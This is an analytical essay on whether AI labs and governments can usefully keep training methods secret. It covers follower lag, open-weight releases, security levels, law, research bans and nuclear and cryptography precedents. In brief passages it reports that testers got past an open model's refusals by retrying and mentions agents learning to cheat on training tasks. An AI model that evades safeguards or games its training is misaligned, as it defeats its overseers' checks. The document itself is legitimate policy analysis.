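Compute seems to be the easiest cause of a follower's delay to subtract. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 11 times less. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a follower with 11 times less compute should need a little over a year to match the leader, even if it knows all the leader's methods. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 in half that time. After subtracting the effect of compute, the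 delay attributable to secrecy therefore seems to be negative.

That result shows how large the other causes can be, but it makes no sense as an estimate of secrecy's effect. Moonshot may have trained on other models' answers, prepared for the tests, or had better methods than OpenAI. The estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, could also be wrong. Epoch lists no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

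Comparing two models built on the same base removes some of this uncertainty. noze reports that Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and attributes every gain to post-training. More pre-training therefore can't explain the improvement between June and August, but it could still have come from a better recipe, more practice tasks, more post-training compute or distillation.

A leading company could run a much better test by applying its own post-training recipe to a published base model, with as much compute as a follower had used, and comparing the result with the follower's model. A second run with the same recipe but only public training tasks would separate the value of the recipe from the value of the data. But the company would have little reason to publish the results, because competitors would learn how much they were missing.

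Some advantages would persist even if the leaders published everything they knew. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower that knew how to do this could still have too few users for it to work.

Money alone also can't explain which followers are closest. Amazon can surely afford more compute than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. Amazon may have lacked some of Moonshot's methods, but it may also have put less effort into Ergo or kept a better model for itself.

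Followers have not fallen further behind as the leaders have published less, which is weak evidence that secrecy is not the main cause of the lag. OpenAI stopped describing its training methods when it released GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months, and followers have usually caught up with later models sooner than that. But followers also gained compute, experience and stronger models to learn from in those years, so secrecy may have slowed them by months that they made up in other ways.

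Better estimates would require knowing when models finished training, how much compute each stage used, what share of the training text came from other models, and when each follower first used a given method. Companies publish very little of this information.

### After the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, a small group can use the model without knowing any training secrets. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 produced for about $1,000 each required no such secrets. Such models' refusals are also a weak barrier. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's tests, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by retrying. At list prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

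A small group would still need hardware. K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights, which would fill about three terabytes of memory at one byte each. The group would have to rent a cluster of chips or go through a hosting firm, and the firm might notice what the group was doing.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a training secret can still hold back a rival that wants to build the next model, but it no longer keeps the published model's abilities from anyone. An elicitation secret may become more dangerous, because many more people now have a model to use it on.

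A training secret therefore protects against small groups only until the first capable follower publishes its weights. That date depends on both the follower's know-how and its willingness to publish. On December 3, K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by 93 days and Ergo trailed them by 177. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro's weights private, the best open-weight model would have been Ergo or something better. Publishing them therefore advanced what anyone can download by up to 84 days. By comparison, a leader that hides half its efficiency gains for six months delays a compute-poor follower by about three months.

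Withholding a model helps only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. Suppose three developers reach a dangerous capability four, six and seven months after the leader, and each would normally publish at once. Persuading the first of these three to withhold its weights delays publication by two months, and persuading the first two delays it by three. A longer delay would require an agreement that includes all three.

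Open-weight releases currently receive less official scrutiny in the United States than releases of closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but so far does not cover open-weight ones.

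## What guarding know-how takes in companies and in law

The precautions needed to guard a method against theft depend mainly on who is trying to steal it. Ordinary precautions will stop most amateurs, but a company that wants to keep out a major intelligence service may have to control where its researchers live and whom they talk to. The law adds some protection, though legislators wrote most of it with other kinds of secrets in mind.

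### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five cumulative insight security levels, each designed to protect against a stronger adversary than the last. The levels build on an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights.

| Level | Adversary | Resources for one operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, encryption, intrusion detection |
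| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's own access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff activity, no personal devices |
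| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, offline networks, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, staff with one country's security clearance, no remote work |

RAND makes a weaker claim for the top level of its scale than for the bottom. It says a level 1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it faces.

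Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many leading developers may already follow. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. Above level 3, a company would probably need help from national-security agencies. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a company that waits until it has a method worth protecting at level 5 will start too late.

A company doesn't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

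### Dividing up the knowledge

A company can keep a weights file on a few guarded servers, but it can't do the same with a method, because the people who use it have to know it. RAND's main principle is therefore compartmentalisation, which means giving each part of the knowledge only to the people who need it. For example, a company might separate network designs from data processing, or general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities. The second split would let it guard a hacking scaffold much more strictly than a kernel that only makes a chatbot cheaper to run.

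Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of getting into any one compartment, and a company divides a recipe among four. If the four attempts are independent, the thief has a less than 1% chance of getting the whole recipe, down from 30% if it were all in one place. But the chance of getting at least one part rises to 76%. Compartments therefore work well for a long recipe that is useless in pieces, but badly for one-sentence ideas that are each valuable alone.

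Guarding know-how by dividing researchers into closed groups prevents some conversations between them. Sixty researchers who can all talk freely form 1,770 pairs, while six closed groups of ten form 270. Most of the other 1,500 pairs would never have talked anyway, but nobody can tell in advance which conversations would have produced something.

AI tools make the division harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal one team's method to a member of another. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban assistants that don't run locally. A company could give each compartment its own assistant, but it would then lose much of the benefit of a model that can connect different teams' work. That loss will grow as models do more of the research.

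### One request at three levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. Its training team has developed a recipe that reaches a given capability with much less compute than competitors use. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, because her team is deciding which data to prioritise.

At level 1, an employee can message a colleague, open the training team's repository and read the whole recipe. The company encrypts its communications and logs the exchange, but any employee can open any team's work, so a thief who takes over one employee's account can read everything too.

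At level 3, Chen gets a summary instead of the recipe. The person responsible for the training compartment approves her request, and a researcher in that compartment summarizes how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques. The summary passes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because these two compartments have not exchanged material before. Someone who broke into the data team's systems would get only the summary. An insider who tried to collect material from several compartments would leave a trail of requests.

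At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe and can't contact them. Her request goes through administrators who may know that the recipe exists but not its technical content. Two researchers in a separate, shielded building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her team's compartment on a storage device. The two compartments share no network, staff or suppliers, so a spy needs a separate operation against each.

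RAND doesn't estimate how long any of this takes. If Chen needs five rounds of questions, and each takes two days at level 3 or a week at level 5, she will spend ten days or five weeks on something that might have taken an afternoon. She may also get a worse answer, because a summary can leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about but that she could have noticed in the full recipe. For a very short secret, even the summary may reveal too much, since a good researcher could guess the trick from how efficiency changes with the data.

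### The experts behind the levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. They listed 44 kinds of attack, including six that they had not needed in their framework for weights.

The experts worried most about leaks through people, such as careless talk, deceived employees and former staff. They rated these threats as highly feasible for every class of adversary, including amateurs. Technical controls can do little to stop an employee from explaining too much at a conference.

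The ratings come from experts' yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means experts widely agreed that an attack could work, not that any given attempt is likely to succeed.

The panel consisted mainly of security specialists. Only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge threats than the effects of countermeasures on a laboratory. The experts largely agreed about basic precautions and the importance of vetting and monitoring staff. They disagreed about measures that would hurt productivity and about expensive physical protection, which most participants from intelligence agencies thought essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted. Supporters and sceptics of strict security generally agreed that the threat was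 real and that strict security would cost a great deal, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that cost.

### What security costs research

At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment and may have to live on site. Only people cleared by a single country can see the protected methods. Leading American companies employ many researchers from abroad, including China, and would have to move them to other work or lose them. Some of those who left would take what they know to a competitor.

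Slower research can also shrink a company's lead over its rivals. Suppose a company leads a rival by six months and both progress at the same speed. If strict security slows the company by a fifth and doesn't affect the rival, the lead disappears in two and a half years. But if a fifth of the rival's progress had come from stolen methods, and the new security stops the theft, the lead stays at six months.

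If the leading developer slows down, new dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily raise catastrophic risk. It does raise the risk if the lead passes to a developer that is more careless or that publishes its model weights.

Strict security would slow safety research too, and might slow it more than work on capabilities. Much safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available. Researchers try to make it misbehave, examine its internal calculations and test whether a monitoring system catches the misbehavior. They need broad access to the model, often have to move large amounts of data out of an experiment, and benefit when many people look for problems. Under strict security, they would wait for approvals, export less data and have fewer colleagues to discuss a worrying result with.

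This objection is strongest against locking up weights. A researcher who tests whether a model deceives its users needs the model, but rarely needs the kernels that make it run faster or the rule that set its size. Reinforcement-learning recipes are an exception, because someone who wants to know why an agent learned to cheat may need to see its training tasks and how the developer scored them. A company could reduce the damage by giving its safety staff access to those compartments, although each extra person makes a leak more likely.

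### Trade secrets and state secrets

Companies can already use trade-secret law to protect their know-how. In the United States, the law covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further use, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against Linwei Ding.

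Trade secret law is designed to protect property, which limits its use in preventing a catastrophe. It allows competitors to discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. It leaves departing employees free to use their general skill and experience, and California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Damages can compensate the owner after a leak but can't make the method secret again, and the threat of a lawsuit will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. The law also doesn't require a company to keep a dangerous method secret, so the owner can publish it at any time.

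A government can go further by making information secret regardless of who owns it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites two American precedents, one of which is the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act. This rule classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, without anyone having to decide that a particular document is sensitive. It can apply even to a private researcher who has never worked for the government. Such a rule could therefore restrain people whom trade-secret law does not cover, such as an American academic who finds a method independently and wants to publish it.

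Nuclear secrecy has a mixed record, and a similar rule for AI would be harder to write. Nuclear weapon design is a fairly distinct subject with few civilian uses. A rule covering every method that makes training much cheaper would include a large share of ordinary computer science, and researchers often can't tell what a method will do until they have tried it at scale. Such a law would also face free-speech challenges. A narrower rule might cover only methods aimed at a dangerous domain, such as software that makes models better at designing pathogens, but it would miss the general methods that worry people most.

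The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government block publication of a patent application if publishing it could harm national security. The act seems much less useful for algorithmic secrets. A patent gives the inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention, so a company that wants to hide a training method normally won't apply for one.

### Export controls on know-how

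American export rules can restrict what a company tells its own employees. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The company then needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material there. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, and published information is exempt.

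This affects algorithmic secrets only if the government lists them. In 2025 the list covered know-how for advanced chips but had no general entry for methods of training models. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of the closed models trained with the most compute, but not the methods behind them. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

The department has since shown that it can act quickly against particular models. By June 22, 2026, it had barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen. Its July 6 issue reports that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. Both measures concerned access to finished models.

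If the department listed training methods, a company would need licences for some of its researchers. That would reduce the number of people who could leak a method, but it might also push good researchers towards employers in other countries.

China is further along in regulating know-how directly. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that, besides the malware tools mentioned earlier, the proposed ban covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

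Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Public comment closed on November 15, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement. An account linked to China's state broadcaster said in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them overseas.

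Because public technology is exempt, a control on a technology lasts only until somebody publishes it. New open-source releases would need a licence, but the commerce ministry promises to grant one automatically and almost at once, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

So the draft as proposed would do little to delay a small group waiting for the next open-weight model. Its main effect on such releases may be that the government learns what companies intend to publish. If officials later stopped granting some of those licences automatically, they could hold back a release by Moonshot or Z.ai, which could delay small groups more than anything an American company does to protect its own methods. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting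 foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

### Restricting the research itself

All of these tools are meant to stop know-how from spreading. Some people who fear the largest catastrophes want governments to ban certain research under an international agreement. Scher leaves open which research to ban and asks how countries could check that others were complying. He lists 28 mechanisms that might help, from protected channels for whistleblowers to automatic review of training code.

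Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project, an established company might break the rules while doing permitted work, and academics or other researchers with few resources might carry on out of conviction. Companies are the easiest to check because inspectors know where they are. An AI system could screen their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect legitimate trade secrets. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably work best against secret projects.

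Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took only a handful of chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But methods whose benefit appears only in large runs are harder to develop unnoticed because they need far more chips. Inspectors could also examine training runs in large, declared data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might still discover a method on a few chips, but it would struggle to use it on the biggest machines.

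Scher includes guarding existing algorithms and data among the 28 mechanisms, but he expects limited results from it. Keeping today's methods from spreading would delay forbidden projects at first, but a project that starts six months behind can do its own research, and other countries would have no way of knowing how far it had advanced.

A ban could slow progress much more. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If efficiency now improves tenfold a year, a hundredfold gain takes two years. Under a ban, the same gain would take 20 to 200 years if progress fell in proportion to effort, or about 6 to 20 years if progress fell only with the square root of effort because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first.

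But a ban would need an agreement that does not exist and much more intrusive surveillance than a company's own security programme. There is an obvious risk that governments would misuse that surveillance. The technology isn't ready either. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates both the protection of algorithmic secrets and a ban on dangerous algorithmic research "medium" for readiness, meaning that each would take significant effort to put into practice.

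Automation could also undo the effect of a ban. At present, a secret project needs skilled people, who are scarce and may reveal it. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier development, few enough for governments to watch. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator would need only a capable model and enough unmonitored chips to run it.

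## What a delay would buy, with the nuclear and cryptographic precedents

Guarding a method buys time, and the time is worth having only if somebody uses it. At its strongest, the case for protection runs like this:

1. Some unpublished methods would help more people build or use a model capable of mass harm, or help a careless developer overtake a careful one.
2. Guarding those methods keeps them from at least some of these people for months or years.
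3. Others can use that time to repair software, learn to control more capable systems or agree on rules, so that less harm follows when the methods do spread.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of guarding.

If all four premises hold, developers and governments should guard those methods. The argument's supporters disagree mainly about what the time is for.

### Three reasons for wanting time

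Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the argument in Situational Awareness (2024). He predicted that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed that better methods make training about 3.2 times more efficient each year, before counting gains from post-training, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their methods to themselves. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth about 10 times as much compute, and a four-year lead about 100 times as much. A six-month lead, closer to the lags researchers have measured since, is worth only 1.8 times as much.

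He also expected that no number of chips could make up for lacking some methods. Developers were running out of useful text to train on, and he thought a Chinese lab without the next set of methods, such as reinforcement learning, would stop making progress however much it spent.

Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly for safety. He argued that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very capable systems safe, while one to two months would mean a frantic race with no margin. A footnote lists some uses for the time: six more months of research on keeping such systems under control, work on defences against newly invented weapons, and a chance for people to think before they decide.

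Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China and the United States may disagree about who should lead in AI, but neither wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen. Governments already restrict fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons for the same reason. The paper proposes similar controls for AI: tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and making companies' models harder to misuse. The argument applies to secret methods mainly when they would improve a model that terrorists can download or help someone else publish a dangerous one.

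Hendrycks and colleagues are much warier of a commanding lead than Aschenbrenner is. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. If they are right, a lead long enough to provide a comfortable margin for safety could also provoke an attack.

Barnett and Scher would use the time for an international halt to frontier development, which might last decades. They regard racing for a national lead as highly dangerous, although they accept that protecting the secrets would serve either plan. They call for research on which past controls on information worked, how much secure facilities slow researchers down, and what anyone can do once a secret is out. They also suggest that many years of private research could widen the gap between public knowledge and the best methods, making it harder for a rogue project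 to catch up.

### Whether the breakthroughs leaked on schedule

Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. No public evidence confirms that they did. The known theft of methods from OpenAI took place in 2023, before his forecast, and the material Linwei Ding took from Google was mainly about chips. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, not of stealing methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about suspected distillers that April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

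Chinese developers did get the most important new method, or an equivalent. DeepSeek published its own recipe for a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1. Aschenbrenner was right that such secrets would not stay American for long, but apparently wrong that China needed a leak to get them. This weakens his case, because tighter security at OpenAI would not have stopped DeepSeek's researchers from running their own experiments.

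However, a successful theft might not have been discovered yet. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Soviet atomic spies, recounts that British and American intelligence identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy only in 1949, years after he had passed on the design of the atomic bomb. The public learned about another spy, Ted Hall, in 1995.

### When a delay reduces harm

Suppose attackers will get a new hacking ability in six months, and defenders need nine months to repair their software. The defenders are then exposed for three months. If secrecy delays the attackers by two months, the exposure falls to one month. A three-month delay removes it entirely, and a longer one adds nothing. But if the defenders start work only when the attacks begin, they are exposed for nine months however long the delay, so secrecy postpones the damage without reducing it.

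Anthropic gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Mozilla, at least, got much better bug reports for Firefox.

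The head start probably depended on keeping the training methods secret as well as restricting the model. With Anthropic's methods and enough chips, a competitor might have released an equally capable model that spring without any restriction.

The head start was also short. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The British institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so attackers could expect to download something comparable between August and November, or somewhat later if Mythos Preview really was ahead of the trend. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) relays a late-August open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled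 attacks. The letter urged them to act decisively while the "defenders' window" was open, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

Even after a flaw is fixed, exploits built from the published fix, like those in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, endanger anyone who has not installed the update. Finding flaws faster therefore does little for a hospital that takes three months to update its computers.

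Defence may never catch up with some dangers. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on better defences because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. In that case, a six-month delay would prevent attacks during those six months but leave the world no safer afterwards, unless governments had used the time for a lasting measure, such as requiring every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders.

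A leading developer could also use its lead to make its own systems safer, though whether it would do so depends partly on its rivals. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are closely matched, since anyone who slows down for safety may lose. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex model in which a close race can sometimes be safer than an uneven one, because a hostile competitor that is far behind may take extreme risks when it has no other chance of winning. The essay still predicts that espionage will increase the risk overall, mainly by making competitors more hostile.

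Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, warns developers not to count on a lead. He draws on the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime effort to build the bomb, and its secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Even with security as strict as the project's, he expects key ideas to leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough. A developer that put off its safety research until it had a very powerful system could find its competitors only just behind.

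### How much time Soviet spies saved

Staff at Los Alamos lived on site, and the authorities tightly controlled their contact with the outside world. The FBI checked the backgrounds of everyone on the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Fewer than one in a thousand were Soviet spies, but together they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, exploded on August 29, 1949, was a copy of that design.

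The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, so spying saved two to three years. Ord gives one to two years as a common estimate. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that the material greatly reduced their uncertainty. The paper argues that this is too sceptical, since checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. About two years seems a fair estimate.

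Those years may have mattered a good deal. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. He agreed to one in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet atomic weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. The essay suggests that without the spies, the Korean War might have begun later or not at all. This is speculation, and Stalin's decision had other causes too.

The stolen design also weakened a control on materials. The United States and its allies had bought up most of the world's known high-grade uranium ore. Separating enough uranium for the simplest type of bomb from the poor ore that was left would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets. They could make plutonium from that ore more easily, and their spies had told them how to build a plutonium bomb. An efficiency secret could similarly undermine export controls on AI chips by letting a state with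 few chips do more with them.

American officials had trouble planning around their monopoly because they didn't know how long it would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects forecasts of the first Soviet bomb that range from two years to twenty years to never. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. A popular forecast in both 1945 and 1949 was that the bomb was five years away. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. A company that can't tell whether its method will stay secret for three months or three years will find it just as hard to plan.

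Secrecy could also backfire. Ord reports that in 1940 the Soviets worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when prominent physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the American government issued an official account of the project. It later removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second release, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line learned that the problem was important. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible.

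Aschenbrenner prefers a case where secrecy seems to have worked. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and ruled graphite out. With no published result to correct the error, the Germans turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. But Ord notes that Soviet scientists did publish work on graphite's relevant properties, and that the countries that most needed it apparently failed to notice. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, German leaders also decided in about October 1941 against an effort on the American scale. The error over graphite may therefore have made little difference.

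### What the Soviets still had to learn by doing

People can write down and copy explicit knowledge, but they acquire tacit knowledge through practice and cannot fully put it into words. An example is a feel for whether a small change will ruin a design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented.

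Physicists underestimated from the start how hard it would be to design the atomic bomb. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos because the design work would be too easy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi relate in The Independent. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

The Soviets had the plans for a bomb and still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Dennis explains that they had to build an entire nuclear industry and reinvent the practices behind it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1952. That year the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock over the tower that held the device. The designers were also trying new materials and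 techniques, so inexperience was not the only cause. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it.

Designing a bomb on paper was much easier than making one. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They did not have to find the uranium or build the factories, which Gordin identifies as the slowest parts of the Soviet effort.

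### Where the comparison with software fails

A thief can use a stolen training method much faster than the Soviets could use a stolen bomb design. The Soviets needed machinists who knew how to shape plutonium, but much of a training method already exists as code, and a copy runs as well as the original. The thief can test it on rented chips within days. Only a method for very large training runs poses a similar problem, because the thief still has to assemble the chips, the power supply and a team that can keep them all working.

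Tacit knowledge does exist in AI. Experienced engineers recognise why a large training run is failing, and good researchers have what *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. But such knowledge can lose its importance. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine. AI agents may do the same for AI research, since a follower whose agent can diagnose a failed run needs fewer people who have seen one before.

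Whether the recipient publishes the secret may matter even more. Stalin had no reason to publish the plutonium design, so after the theft two governments knew it instead of one. France did not test a bomb until 1960, and China did not until 1964. By contrast, an AI secret that reaches Moonshot or Z.ai may soon be public.

### The weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

In late 2026 governments and AI companies faced a similar choice about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Knowing the cryptographic secrets would not help anyone train an AI model more cheaply, but the case is a recent test of whether people can hold back dangerous knowledge and use the time gained.

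On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so users have to replace the affected methods rather than just correct a programming error. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods that the American standards agency chose to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

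According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the discussions back to the summer and adds that Google had made similar progress, though less. In this account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

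A delay is more useful for a secret way to break current encryption than for most secrets, because defenders already have replacement methods to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If attackers learn the secret after everyone has switched, it will have lost most of its value to them, though spies could still decrypt traffic they have already recorded. With a leaked method for cheaper training, defenders can't switch to anything that stops the method from working, so they have to prepare for whatever attacks the resulting models make possible.

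Even with a good remedy, secrecy makes the defenders' work harder. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the joint statement names no affected algorithm. The statement leaves open, for example, whether the weaknesses extend to the mathematics of elliptic curves, which Bitcoin's signatures rest on. Outsiders can't check the findings either. Anthropic had published other attacks in July, including one on a weakened version of the signature scheme HAWK. Anyone could verify that attack by running the code for a few hours, according to the cryptographer's commentary *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Despite the secrecy, the December warning helps attackers a little, because anyone with a capable model now knows that there is something to find.

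Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and others will probably follow. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom they cite, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), makes a strong case against an indefinite pause. It is less persuasive against a pause of several months while banks and governments change their systems, because a discovery may still take that long to spread. But a pause on all cryptography research would stop the companies from testing the replacement methods, and cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break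 it.

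## What guarding know-how costs in concentrated power and lost scrutiny

Keeping methods for building AI secret makes leaks less likely, but it also slows research inside a company and can concentrate power, hide dangerous mistakes from outsiders and raise the rewards of winning an AI race. The same trade-off applies to cryptography research. If OpenAI and Anthropic confined theirs to a small team in close contact with the NSA, fewer people could leak the findings, check them or object to how the agency used them.

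### Who gains power from a secret

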